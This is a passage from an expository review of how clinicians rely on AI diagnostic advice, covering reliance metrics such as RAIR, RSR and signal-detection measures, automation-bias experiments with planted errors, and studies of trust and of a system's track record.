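The clinician would score 70 alone, and the AI would score 85. If she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the advice can change her score only in the 29 cases where they disagree. She adopts the AI's answer in 14 of the 22 cases where it is right and keeps her own in five of the seven where it is wrong. Adding the 63 cases that both get right, her final score is 63 + 14 + 5 = 82.

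Two measures describe these choices. Raees and Papangelis trace them to a 2023 framework by Schemmer and colleagues.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which she adopts the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which she was first wrong and the AI right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which she keeps her right answer ÷ cases in which she was first right and the AI wrong

| | Correct | RAIR | RSR | Agreement rate | Switching rate |
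|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 70 | 0% | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| The clinician in the example | 82 | 64% | 71% | 87% | 16% |
| Accepts everything | 85 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 29% |
| Discriminates perfectly | 92 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 22% |

The clinician would have scored three points more by accepting all of the AI's advice. Rejecting some of it saved five of her seven right answers when the AI was wrong, but lost eight of the 22 corrections it offered when she was wrong. Her scepticism was poorly calibrated, because doubt helps only when it falls mainly on wrong advice. If she still kept five right answers, she would have to adopt at least 18 of the 22 corrections to score higher than she would by accepting everything.

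Her average also hides some harm. She improved from 70 to 82, but in two cases she gave up a correct diagnosis because the AI was wrong. In a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians corrected 110 answers after seeing an AI's advice but also changed 23 from right to wrong. A hospital that looked only at the improvement in accuracy would miss the cases in which the AI made the diagnosis worse.

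Blind acceptance is also unsafe, even though it scores 85, because it loses all seven diagnoses that only the clinician had right. If those seven were missed cancers and most of the 22 were needless follow-up scans, accepting everything could do more harm than ignoring the AI. The percentages in the table would not show this, because every mistake counts equally in them.

### What RAIR and RSR leave out

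RAIR and RSR require clinicians to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and asking them to do so may itself change how they use it. On many wards and in many reading rooms, the AI's output is on the screen from the start. Without a first answer, researchers can count wrong final decisions but cannot tell which ones the advice caused.

An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as over-reliance. In the example, the AI is wrong in 15 cases and the clinician ends up wrong in ten of them, an over-reliance rate of 67%. But in eight of those ten, she had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. RSR counts only the seven cases in which she was right at first. She switched to the wrong advice in two of them, or 29%. A reader comparing over-reliance rates from two studies needs to know which method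 each study used.

In those eight cases, the AI's agreement could reassure a clinician who is wrong and unsure, and who might otherwise have ordered another test or asked a colleague. RAIR and RSR omit every case in which the clinician and the AI initially agree, so neither would measure that harm.

A more accurate AI leaves fewer cases for calculating RSR, and here there are only seven. The clinician kept the right answer in five of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 92%, so the clinician might be poor or excellent at resisting wrong advice. Experimenters often get more cases by making the AI wrong more often than a real product would be, but clinicians who see many errors may become more careful.

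Researchers must also decide what counts as adopting the advice. Küper and colleagues counted a rating of a malignant lesion as correct only if it was above 60 on their 100-point scale. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after the AI gave 80 would have moved halfway towards the AI's rating, a weight of advice of 0.5, but RAIR would count this as not adopting the advice. Overall RAIR was 10%, compared with an RSR of 86%, and the threshold may explain some of the dermatologists' apparent reluctance to adopt the AI's advice.

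These measures do not show whether the clinician checked anything. She may keep a right answer out of habit, or adopt one without looking at the scan again. A study of automation bias therefore also needs to record what she viewed or looked up.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A clinician may follow more advice because she has become better at recognising good advice, or because she has become more willing to accept any advice. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity is how well she tells right advice from wrong, and response bias is her general tendency to accept or reject advice.

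Let *H* be the share of right advice that she accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice that she accepts. In the 29 disagreements, *H* is the same as RAIR, and *F* is 1 − RSR. The standard formulas are:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means the clinician accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive *c* means she leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative *c* means she leans towards accepting it.

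For the clinician in the example, *H* is 14/22 and *F* is 2/7, so *d′* is about 0.91 and *c* about 0.11. She has some ability to tell good advice from bad and leans slightly towards rejecting advice. Suppose a warning about AI errors makes her more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad. If she now keeps six of her seven right answers and *d′* stays the same, she adopts only about ten of the 22 corrections. Her score falls from 82 to about 79, although her RSR improves.

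Greater trust would not help her much either. With that sensitivity, she would do best by accepting nearly all the advice, which would give her about 85.5, barely more than accepting all of it. To get close to 92, she has to get better at telling which advice is wrong.

When an AI is usually right, a design feature can improve measured appropriate reliance just by making people follow the AI more often, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no sign that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice depended on whether the advice was right, and they warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

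The formulas need many cases. They give no finite value when *H* or *F* is 0% or 100%, which often happens with only seven pieces of wrong advice, so researchers have to adjust the proportions slightly. The formulas also assume that how convincing advice seems is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong advice, which a small experiment can hardly test.

### Separating wrong reliance from poor discrimination

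RAIR and RSR score a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this mixes up two problems. A clinician may have the wrong idea of how good the AI is overall, or she may know how good it is but be unable to tell which recommendations are wrong. Scoring by outcome can also be unfair to her. If the AI was 95% likely to be right given everything she could see, following it was reasonable even if it turned out to be wrong.

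Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. In the example, it is 16/29, or 55%. They compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information and always chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. Their framework uses four scores:

- The baseline is the better of the AI's score and the human's score alone, here 85.
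- The benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would score by choosing case by case. If the available information always reveals who is right, this is 92.
- The constrained benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would score if she had to accept the AI's answer as often as the real clinician did.
- The observed score is 82.

Limited to 16 acceptances, the rational decision-maker would accept the AI's answer only when it is right and would keep all seven of her own right answers. She would score 63 + 16 + 7 = 86. The clinician's shortfall of ten points therefore has two parts. Six points, from 92 to 86, are reliance loss, because she accepts the AI's answer too rarely. The other four, from 86 to 82, are discrimination loss, because two of the 16 answers she accepted were wrong. Each of these errors lowers her score by two points, one for the right answer she gave up and one for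 the correction she could have accepted instead.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is how much a perfect combination of human and AI could add. Here the gap is seven points, so reliance loss becomes 6/7, or 0.86, and discrimination loss becomes 4/7, or 0.57. The two add up to more than 1 because the clinician does worse than the AI alone.

The benchmark is the hardest part to establish. If nothing about the patient or the output distinguishes the 22 cases from the seven, even a rational decision-maker can do no better than accept every AI answer and score 85. The clinician in the example must have had some useful information, because accepting the AI's answer in 16 of the 29 disagreements at random would have given her about 78 on average. But her score of 82 does not show how much more she could have known. Guo and colleagues therefore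 calculate a range. For the generous estimate, they treat every case in the data as fully predictable. For the cautious one, they group similar cases and test the resulting rule on data not used to create it.

The framework can change the conclusions drawn from a study. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted its answers too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting answers in the wrong cases, so reducing their trust overall would have helped little. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal collaboration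 could add almost nothing to its score.

Neither experiment involved clinicians, and most of the work behind these measures did not either. The participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The arithmetic is the same for doctors, but a doctor knows things about the patient that may never enter the researchers' data, which makes the benchmark even harder to estimate.

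### Acceptance rates in hospital records

Hospital software can easily record how often clinicians accept an AI system's recommendations. Finding out whether those recommendations were right is much harder, and an acceptance rate is of little use without that information. The clinician in the example agreed with the AI in 87 of 100 cases, but she had already reached the same answer in 71 of them, so the advice changed only 16 decisions. If all 16 changes corrected mistakes, she would be right in 86 cases. If she instead gave up seven right answers and corrected nine wrong ones, she would be right in 72. The hospital would record 87% acceptance either way.

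If clinicians accept more recommendations after a training course, they might have become better at recognising good advice, or they might have stopped checking it. The recorded response also may not match what they did, since a nurse can dismiss an alert and treat the patient anyway, or acknowledge it just to clear the screen. When the system fails to flag a problem, there is no recommendation to accept or reject, so acceptance rates do not capture errors of omission.

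Even a hospital that follows up its patients may learn whether the AI's advice was correct in only some cases. If a radiologist accepts an area the AI marked as suspicious, a biopsy may show whether it was cancer, but if she dismisses it, it may be years before anyone finds out. Accuracy calculated from the biopsied cases alone would leave out most of her rejections, including any cancers she dismissed. To judge her reliance on the AI, the hospital would have to establish the diagnosis in a sample of all her cases, including those the AI did not mark.

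## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

Hospitals seldom know which of an AI system's recommendations were wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. They can give clinicians correct advice on some cases and wrong advice on others, then measure how much worse the clinicians do with the wrong advice. These experiments show a good deal about what clinicians do with wrong advice, but much less about why they trusted it.

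### A trial of planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

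*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public record, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Under the scoring plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, their first choice among them, and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

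The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 percentage points.

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice contained planted errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. But some physicians may have caught an error and then stopped believing the sound recommendations too, in which case part of the loss came from under-reliance. The averages also include any physicians who chose not to read the recommendations, so the effect on those who read them could be larger.

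The training did not prevent the loss. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Physicians in the trial's flawed-advice group also received wrong advice in half of their cases, a higher share than in the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews. This may have made them more suspicious than they would be of a real product. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) went on to test a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

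### Whether the AI made the difference

Both groups in the Lahore trial had AI advice, so the 14-point difference compares flawed advice with good advice and doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. If they would have scored 74% unaided, the flawed advice barely lowered their scores, and the gap mostly reflects the benefit of good advice that they missed. The flawed advice would account for nearly all of the gap if their unaided score would have been 85%.

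Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object, in a reply to the trial, that misinformation from any source could explain its result. A physician who receives a confident but mistaken opinion from a senior colleague may also reach the wrong diagnosis. The Lahore researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but to establish that, they would have to show that physicians do worse when the same errors come from a machine than from a person.

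Four groups of physicians would be enough to test this. Two would receive sound advice and two flawed advice, and in each pair the researchers would tell one group that the advice came from an AI system and the other that it came from an experienced colleague. If flawed advice lowered performance by 14 points under both labels, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it lowered performance by 14 points under the AI label and 7 under the colleague's, half of the loss would be specific to AI. A fifth group with no advice would show how much of each loss came from the harm done by flawed advice and how much from missing the help of sound advice.

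Such an experiment would need many more physicians than the Lahore trial, because it compares two differences, each estimated from only half of the physicians. If scores varied as much as they did in Lahore, it would need about 240 physicians across its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that 7-point difference.

Gaube and colleagues had already run a similar comparison with X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays, with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among the radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or a human made no statistically detectable difference.

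This result supports the objection but is not conclusive. Among the radiologists, the label changed the estimated effect of wrong advice by 12%, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way (measured in log-odds, the scale of the researchers' model). The researchers could therefore have missed a moderate difference between AI and human advice. Human experts also wrote the advice, so the experiment could not show whether a language model's fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than its answers deserve. Sánchez raises this concern but found no study that had tested it directly.

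Whether bad advice comes from AI or a person affects the choice of remedy, though it harms the patient either way. If clinicians are just as vulnerable to wrong advice from colleagues, warning them about AI won't solve most of the problem, and they will need better ways to check all advice. AI advice could still be more dangerous in practice, because one faulty system can repeat the same error at hundreds of hospitals.

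### Mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway

Gaube and colleagues also had no group that worked without advice, so a radiologist who missed a broken rib after wrong advice might have missed it unaided. Wrong advice did the most damage on X-rays where the abnormality lay in a place readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lung. Readers may most need help in these places, but they are also least able to recognize wrong advice there.

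Each physician received wrong advice on only two cases, and Gaube and colleagues call a physician "susceptible" if he or she misdiagnosed both. This was true of 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians. The radiologists got about half of these cases right overall. If every radiologist had had an even chance on each case, 25% would have got both wrong and 25% both right. The actual figures were both 28%, so the experiment gives little reason to think that some radiologists are much easier to mislead than others.

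In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses during every consultation, but the physicians could see them in only some. The consultations with hidden diagnoses provided an estimate of how often physicians would have made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its advice. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 39% of the time if it was hidden, after statistical adjustment.

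When the assistant's suggestions were visible, physicians agreed with the wrong ones more than half the time. Most of that agreement would probably have occurred without the advice, because the same cases led both the physicians and the assistant to wrong answers. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to chance, since the study was small. Its cases were also deliberately hard, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Physicians could list up to three diagnoses per consultation, and the assistant raised the share of consultations in which they included the correct one from 62% to 75%. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

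### How often wrong advice prevails

Experiments that record clinicians' answers before they see the advice can leave out these shared mistakes. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) in which they were initially right and the language model was wrong. The rate was 14% among the dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues studied. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7% among pathology experts.

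| Experiment | Clinicians | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists | Wrong diagnoses after wrong advice | About 50% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family physicians | Diagnoses matching a wrong suggestion | 56% if visible, 39% if hidden |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians in dermatology | Right first answers abandoned after wrong advice | 35% |
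| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Right first answers abandoned after wrong advice | 14% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Right first estimates overturned by wrong advice | About 7% |

Much of this range comes from how the studies counted. Küper's dermatologists gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases in which they could have done so, but in only 1.5% of all 5,352 ratings. The tasks also differed, and a dermatologist judging a familiar kind of image against a number on a slider has less reason to defer to the advice than a physician reading a written answer with sources. No single percentage describes how often clinicians follow wrong advice, and an average of these five would be meaningless.

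In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues used a randomised study of written cases to test whether clinicians catch more AI errors when the system shows how it reached its answer. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Systematic errors follow a pattern, which the explanations could have revealed.

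Other experiments on explanations have had mixed results. Jackson and colleagues found 13 that measured clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging. In two others, explanations had the desired effect, and clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing it explain a wrong answer.

### Time pressure and anchoring

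Clinicians in these experiments usually had more time than they would have at work. Rosbach and colleagues varied the time available. Their 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under a time limit.

AI support improved the estimates overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. Experts under the time limit were no more likely to give up a right estimate for a wrong one, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. The 7% rate is within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues found in other specialties. It may include some changes that the AI did not cause, because experts do not always give the same answer when they judge an image twice, and no group repeated the task unaided.

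The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information seen early on. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. The two had nearly equal weight. The AI's weight rose under time pressure, but the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more.

Equal weighting is reasonable when the two estimates are about equally accurate, but it can make the expert's final estimate much less accurate when the AI is badly wrong. Suppose 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the expert first estimated 28%, and the AI predicts 60%. If she gives the two equal weight, she ends up at 44%, and her error grows from 2 percentage points to 14. She needs a reason to give this prediction less weight, and a time limit leaves her less chance to find one.

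Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Higher confidence while using the AI was associated with more reliance. The advice may have produced that confidence, since seeing an estimate close to one's own is reassuring even when both are wrong.

When they were short of time, the experts may have relied on the AI more without trusting it more, because they had less opportunity to do anything else. Trust is only one influence on reliance, so its effect has to be measured separately.

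### How well trust predicts acceptance

Küper and colleagues measured how correct and wrong AI advice affected dermatologists' accuracy. Most of the dermatologists had responded to an email sent to members of the German dermatologists' professional association, and they had 15 years of experience on average. AI advice raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point overall. Accuracy rose by 3 points on images with correct advice and fell by 7 points on images with wrong advice.

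After using the system, the dermatologists rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Each additional point of trust was associated with a RAIR about 5 percentage points higher and an RSR about 7 percentage points lower.

These links are weak. Küper and colleagues write that trust explained 24% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. They seem to have reported the correlation coefficients, 0.24 and 0.21, without squaring them to get the share of variation explained.

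The practical effect was also small. On average, each dermatologist had about six wrong first ratings that the AI could have corrected, and two or three right ones that it could have spoiled. One extra point of trust would be associated with about 0.3 more corrections and 0.2 more spoiled ratings per 24 images. The balance is slightly favourable because the AI was right on 79% of the images and the dermatologists on 63%. With a less accurate system, the same increase in trust could have made the dermatologists' ratings worse.

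A general tendency to trust technology also predicted reliance, apparently because it raised trust in this system. Enthusiasm for technology, a sense of control over it and a liking for mental effort did not predict reliance. More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI less.

The review by Jackson and colleagues seems to give stronger support. It covers studies published between June 2013 and May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. Eleven of the studies examined clinicians' attitudes before they used the AI. According to the review, in ten of those eleven, the attitudes predicted whether clinicians accepted the AI's advice.

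This count combines different measures. Only four of the 11 studies measured trust in AI or technology. Five measured clinicians' confidence in their own ability (one study did both), and three inferred attitudes by comparing responses to AI and human advice. In Gaube's experiment, one of those three, radiologists rated AI advice lower but followed it no less. It must still be among the ten, because Jackson and colleagues name a different study as the sole exception. Küper's study is also among the 11, although its dermatologists rated their trust after using the system. Attitudes do often seem to predict acceptance, but ten out of 11 overstates how consistently trust predicts it. None of the 11 studies tested whether prior attitudes affected the accuracy of clinicians' decisions.

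The review has firmer evidence on wrong advice, which lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, including Gaube's and Jabbour's. Clinicians showed some ability to recognise wrong advice. In two studies they agreed with it less often than with correct advice, and in others it left them less confident in their decisions. Two studies also found that experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts did.

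Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical care, and 12 used simulated AI whose output the researchers controlled. Clinicians in an experiment may take less care because they know that no patient will suffer. They may also be more alert than usual, because taking part in a study of AI advice prompts them to look for mistakes. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Only one of the 45 studies followed clinicians' use of AI over time. It lasted two weeks, and the clinicians' adherence to clinical guidelines rose throughout. None of the studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so the review cannot show how trust develops as clinicians learn which recommendations were right. A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), does not fill this gap. It found that 57 of 140 studies measured trust, 41 of them by asking clinicians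 to report it, and that relatively few of the 140 linked the use of AI to patient outcomes.

### Why the correlation does not reveal the source of trust

Suppose three dermatologists in Küper's study each gave the AI a trust score of 4 out of 5. One trusts technology in general, another has done well with a similar tool for two years, and the third believes the researchers' statement that the AI is 80% accurate. If all three moved equally far towards the AI's ratings, their data would be identical. A researcher would see that trust goes with reliance, but not whether the trust came from temperament, past success or the stated accuracy.

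The effect of the claim is especially hard to detect because Küper and colleagues gave every dermatologist the same figure. It may have raised everyone's trust, but it cannot explain why some trusted the AI more than others. Surveys of hospital staff have the same problem when the hospital has promoted a new system to all of them.

Relying on the AI may also have led the dermatologists to trust it. A dermatologist who has just adopted several of the AI's ratings has a reason to tell herself, and to report on the questionnaire, that she trusts the system. Or she may have noticed that its ratings were often close to hers and concluded that it was good. Asking about trust before the task would rule out both possibilities but leave other explanations open. For example, an inexperienced dermatologist may trust the AI more and, separately, feel less able to defend her own judgement against it,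 and lowering her trust would not give her the experience to resist wrong advice.

A cue may change clinicians' opinions without changing their decisions, as the AI label in Gaube's study seems to have done. A vendor's presentation might likewise raise trust scores across a hospital without leading clinicians to follow more wrong recommendations, or it might increase both. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary the system's record or the claims about it, then give every clinician the same wrong advice.

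## Experiments on repeated experience with a system

Psychologists have often randomly varied the track record of a machine or adviser, but hardly ever in experiments with clinicians. Their experiments show that experience changes how people respond to the next piece of advice, though not always because the experience was good. The experiments with clinicians start with only four to ten correct suggestions in a row and give no clear evidence that such a run makes clinicians less critical.

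### Steady machines and missed failures

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults use a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. The software corrected most, and the participants had to spot and correct the rest. In one condition, the software corrected the same number of faults in every block, 14 of the 16 for half of the participants and nine for the other half. In the other condition, the number alternated between 14 and nine.

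From the second block onwards, people with steady software caught fewer of its failures than people with changeable software, who caught more than 80% after the fourth block. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used steady software improved but still did not catch up. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the same pattern in 40 people, apparently including these 24. The difference became substantial after about 20 minutes and did not appear when watching the gauges was the only task.

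People apparently missed the software's failures because it performed the same way in every block. The results do not support blaming its good record. Among people with steady software, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how often failures were missed between those whose software caught 14 faults and those whose software caught nine. If learned carelessness were the whole explanation, people with the better software should have missed more of its failures. The researchers had predicted the effect of steady performance from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way.

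Only about six people used each kind of steady software, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the record. But if Langer's idea is right, a nurse could stop watching for errors as readily with a mediocre sepsis model as with an excellent one, provided each was wrong at a steady rate.

### Good and poor advisers

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports a better test of the effect of an adviser's track record. As Pálfi and colleagues describe it, participants answered general-knowledge questions with help from an adviser, and were randomly assigned either a good or a poor one. They weren't told which they had, and could find out only from the correct answers, which they saw as they went along. The average weight of advice was 0.26 for the poor adviser and 0.52 for the good one.

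The participants were right to move further towards the better adviser, so experience seems to have improved their calibration. But part of the difference may have come from that adviser's better answers rather than its record, since someone who half remembered the date of a battle could recognise a plausible answer without knowing who gave it. Separating the two influences would require both advisers to give the same wrong answer at the end.

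People do not always come to rely on good advice, even when they can see it work. Pálfi and colleagues cite an experiment by Gardner and Berry in which students without medical training chose drug doses to keep simulated intensive-care patients stable. The researchers told the students the algorithm's advice was good, and the students could watch each patient respond, but their average weight of advice was only about 0.25.

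### Ten correct mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. They gave the radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first of 12 wrong ones.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Bias score when the suggested category was too high |
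|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, and experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong. The bias score, which measures how strongly the radiologists followed suggestions that were too high, was more than three times as high in the least experienced group as in the most experienced.

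*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' assessments of the same brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Experience with the clinical task therefore seems to offer some protection against wrong advice, whatever effect experience with the AI has.

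All the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, so the data can't show whether that start affected their accuracy. The very experienced radiologists graded 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions would have made no difference if an equally experienced group that saw errors from the first mammogram had also scored 45.5%. If that group had scored 65%, the correct suggestions would have lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

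The averages also combine wrong suggestions that came at very different points. A radiologist saw the first wrong suggestion after at least ten correct ones, but by the twelfth wrong suggestion she had already seen 11 errors and might have noticed some of them. If the initial correct suggestions had an effect, it should have been strongest for the first wrong one.

### The first error after four successes

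In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) provide figures for the first error. They recruited 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. After each rating, they learned whether the recommendation was correct and won or lost 10 points accordingly. The first four recommendations were correct and the next two were wrong. Overall, 11 of the 21 were wrong.

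The system's four successes do not seem to have made the participants credulous. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation. The participants accepted 51% of the ten later wrong recommendations, although by then they had learned that the system was often wrong. The first error may have been easier to spot, but each half of the participants saw a different set of cases, and no more than 47% accepted the first error in either set.

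Over the whole experiment, the participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. These figures count 50 missing answers as rejections, which makes little difference. The signal-detection formulas, applied to the totals, give a *d′* of about 0.97 and a *c* of about −0.49, which means that the participants had some ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones but leaned towards accepting. Given how often the system was wrong, they would have done better with a slight leaning towards rejection, but this would have raised their share of right decisions only from 66% to about 69%.

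Trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after statistical adjustment. It also seemed to carry over between cases: participants who rated one recommendation a point higher tended to rate the next one 0.27 points higher. This could mean that a good impression lasts or that some people give high ratings to everything. Choudhury and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations.

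### Does the order of right and wrong suggestions matter?

Dratsch's experiment had no comparison group that received the advice in the reverse order. Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) made that comparison, though without AI, in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*. They gave 38 Dutch residents in internal medicine eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and allowed 75 seconds per case. Half of the residents saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. Mirkin and Albensi (2023) cite the study when they discuss how AI might bias physicians in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease.

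The researchers expected the residents who saw correct suggestions first to accept more of the wrong ones, but these residents accepted 37% of them, compared with 46% among residents who saw the wrong ones first. (These percentages come from the average scores in the paper, which do not match its statement that residents accepted 52% of wrong suggestions.) The difference could easily be due to chance. Judging by the reported standard errors, seeing correct suggestions first could have reduced acceptance of wrong ones by as much as 26 percentage points or increased it by up to about 7.

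A large increase in credulity therefore looks unlikely under these conditions. But the residents worked through a printed booklet, apparently without learning which suggestions were correct. They were simply asked whether they agreed with each diagnosis, so they may not have thought of the suggestions as coming from one adviser with a track record. Van den Berge and colleagues acknowledge that four cases may be too few to build confidence, although they cite research in which people settled into a routine after two repetitions.

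In the earlier checking example, four correct recommendations would leave an expected error rate of one in six, and ten would leave one in 12. Both are far above the 2% at which checking stopped being worthwhile, so the nurses and residents may have stayed alert because they had good reason to. We can infer little from their behaviour about how a radiologist would act after seeing a tool succeed a thousand times.

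### When people see a system fail

A track record can also make people too sceptical. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form opinions of advisers quickly and that a good reputation is easily lost. Psychologists call a similar reaction to software "algorithm aversion". In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

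Later experiments found different effects of experience on trust. Choudhury and colleagues cite work by Kahr and colleagues, in which trust grew as people repeatedly received accurate advice, and work by Yang and colleagues, in which people reacted especially strongly to failures. In experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust sometimes fell while the system was becoming more reliable, and was hard to rebuild after people had used a poor system. If clinicians react this way, staff at a hospital that launches a tool too early may still ignore it after the maker has fixed it.

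In one set of cases in Choudhury's results, average trust fell from 5.38 for the fourth recommendation to 3.56 for the fifth, which was the first wrong one. Participants gave these ratings before they learned that the fifth recommendation was wrong, so they were reacting to the advice itself or to the case, not losing trust because they had learned of an error.

Over the 21 cases, trust fell by about 1.1 points in one set and hardly changed in the other. The sets differed in their cases, the position of some errors and their time limits, any of which could explain the contrast. In both sets, the system's recommendation for the seventeenth case was correct and followed an error. Although the participants had seen the system fail repeatedly by then, 53 of the 68 (78%) accepted this recommendation, slightly below the 84% average for correct recommendations.

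Trust may have held up partly because the errors were frequent. A single error can badly disappoint a user who expects perfection, but Choudhury's participants saw two in their first six cases and had little time to form that expectation. They could also check each recommendation against a short case description. A clinician who cannot check the advice must rely more on the system's reputation, so a visible error might affect her more.

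### Outcomes that contradict the AI

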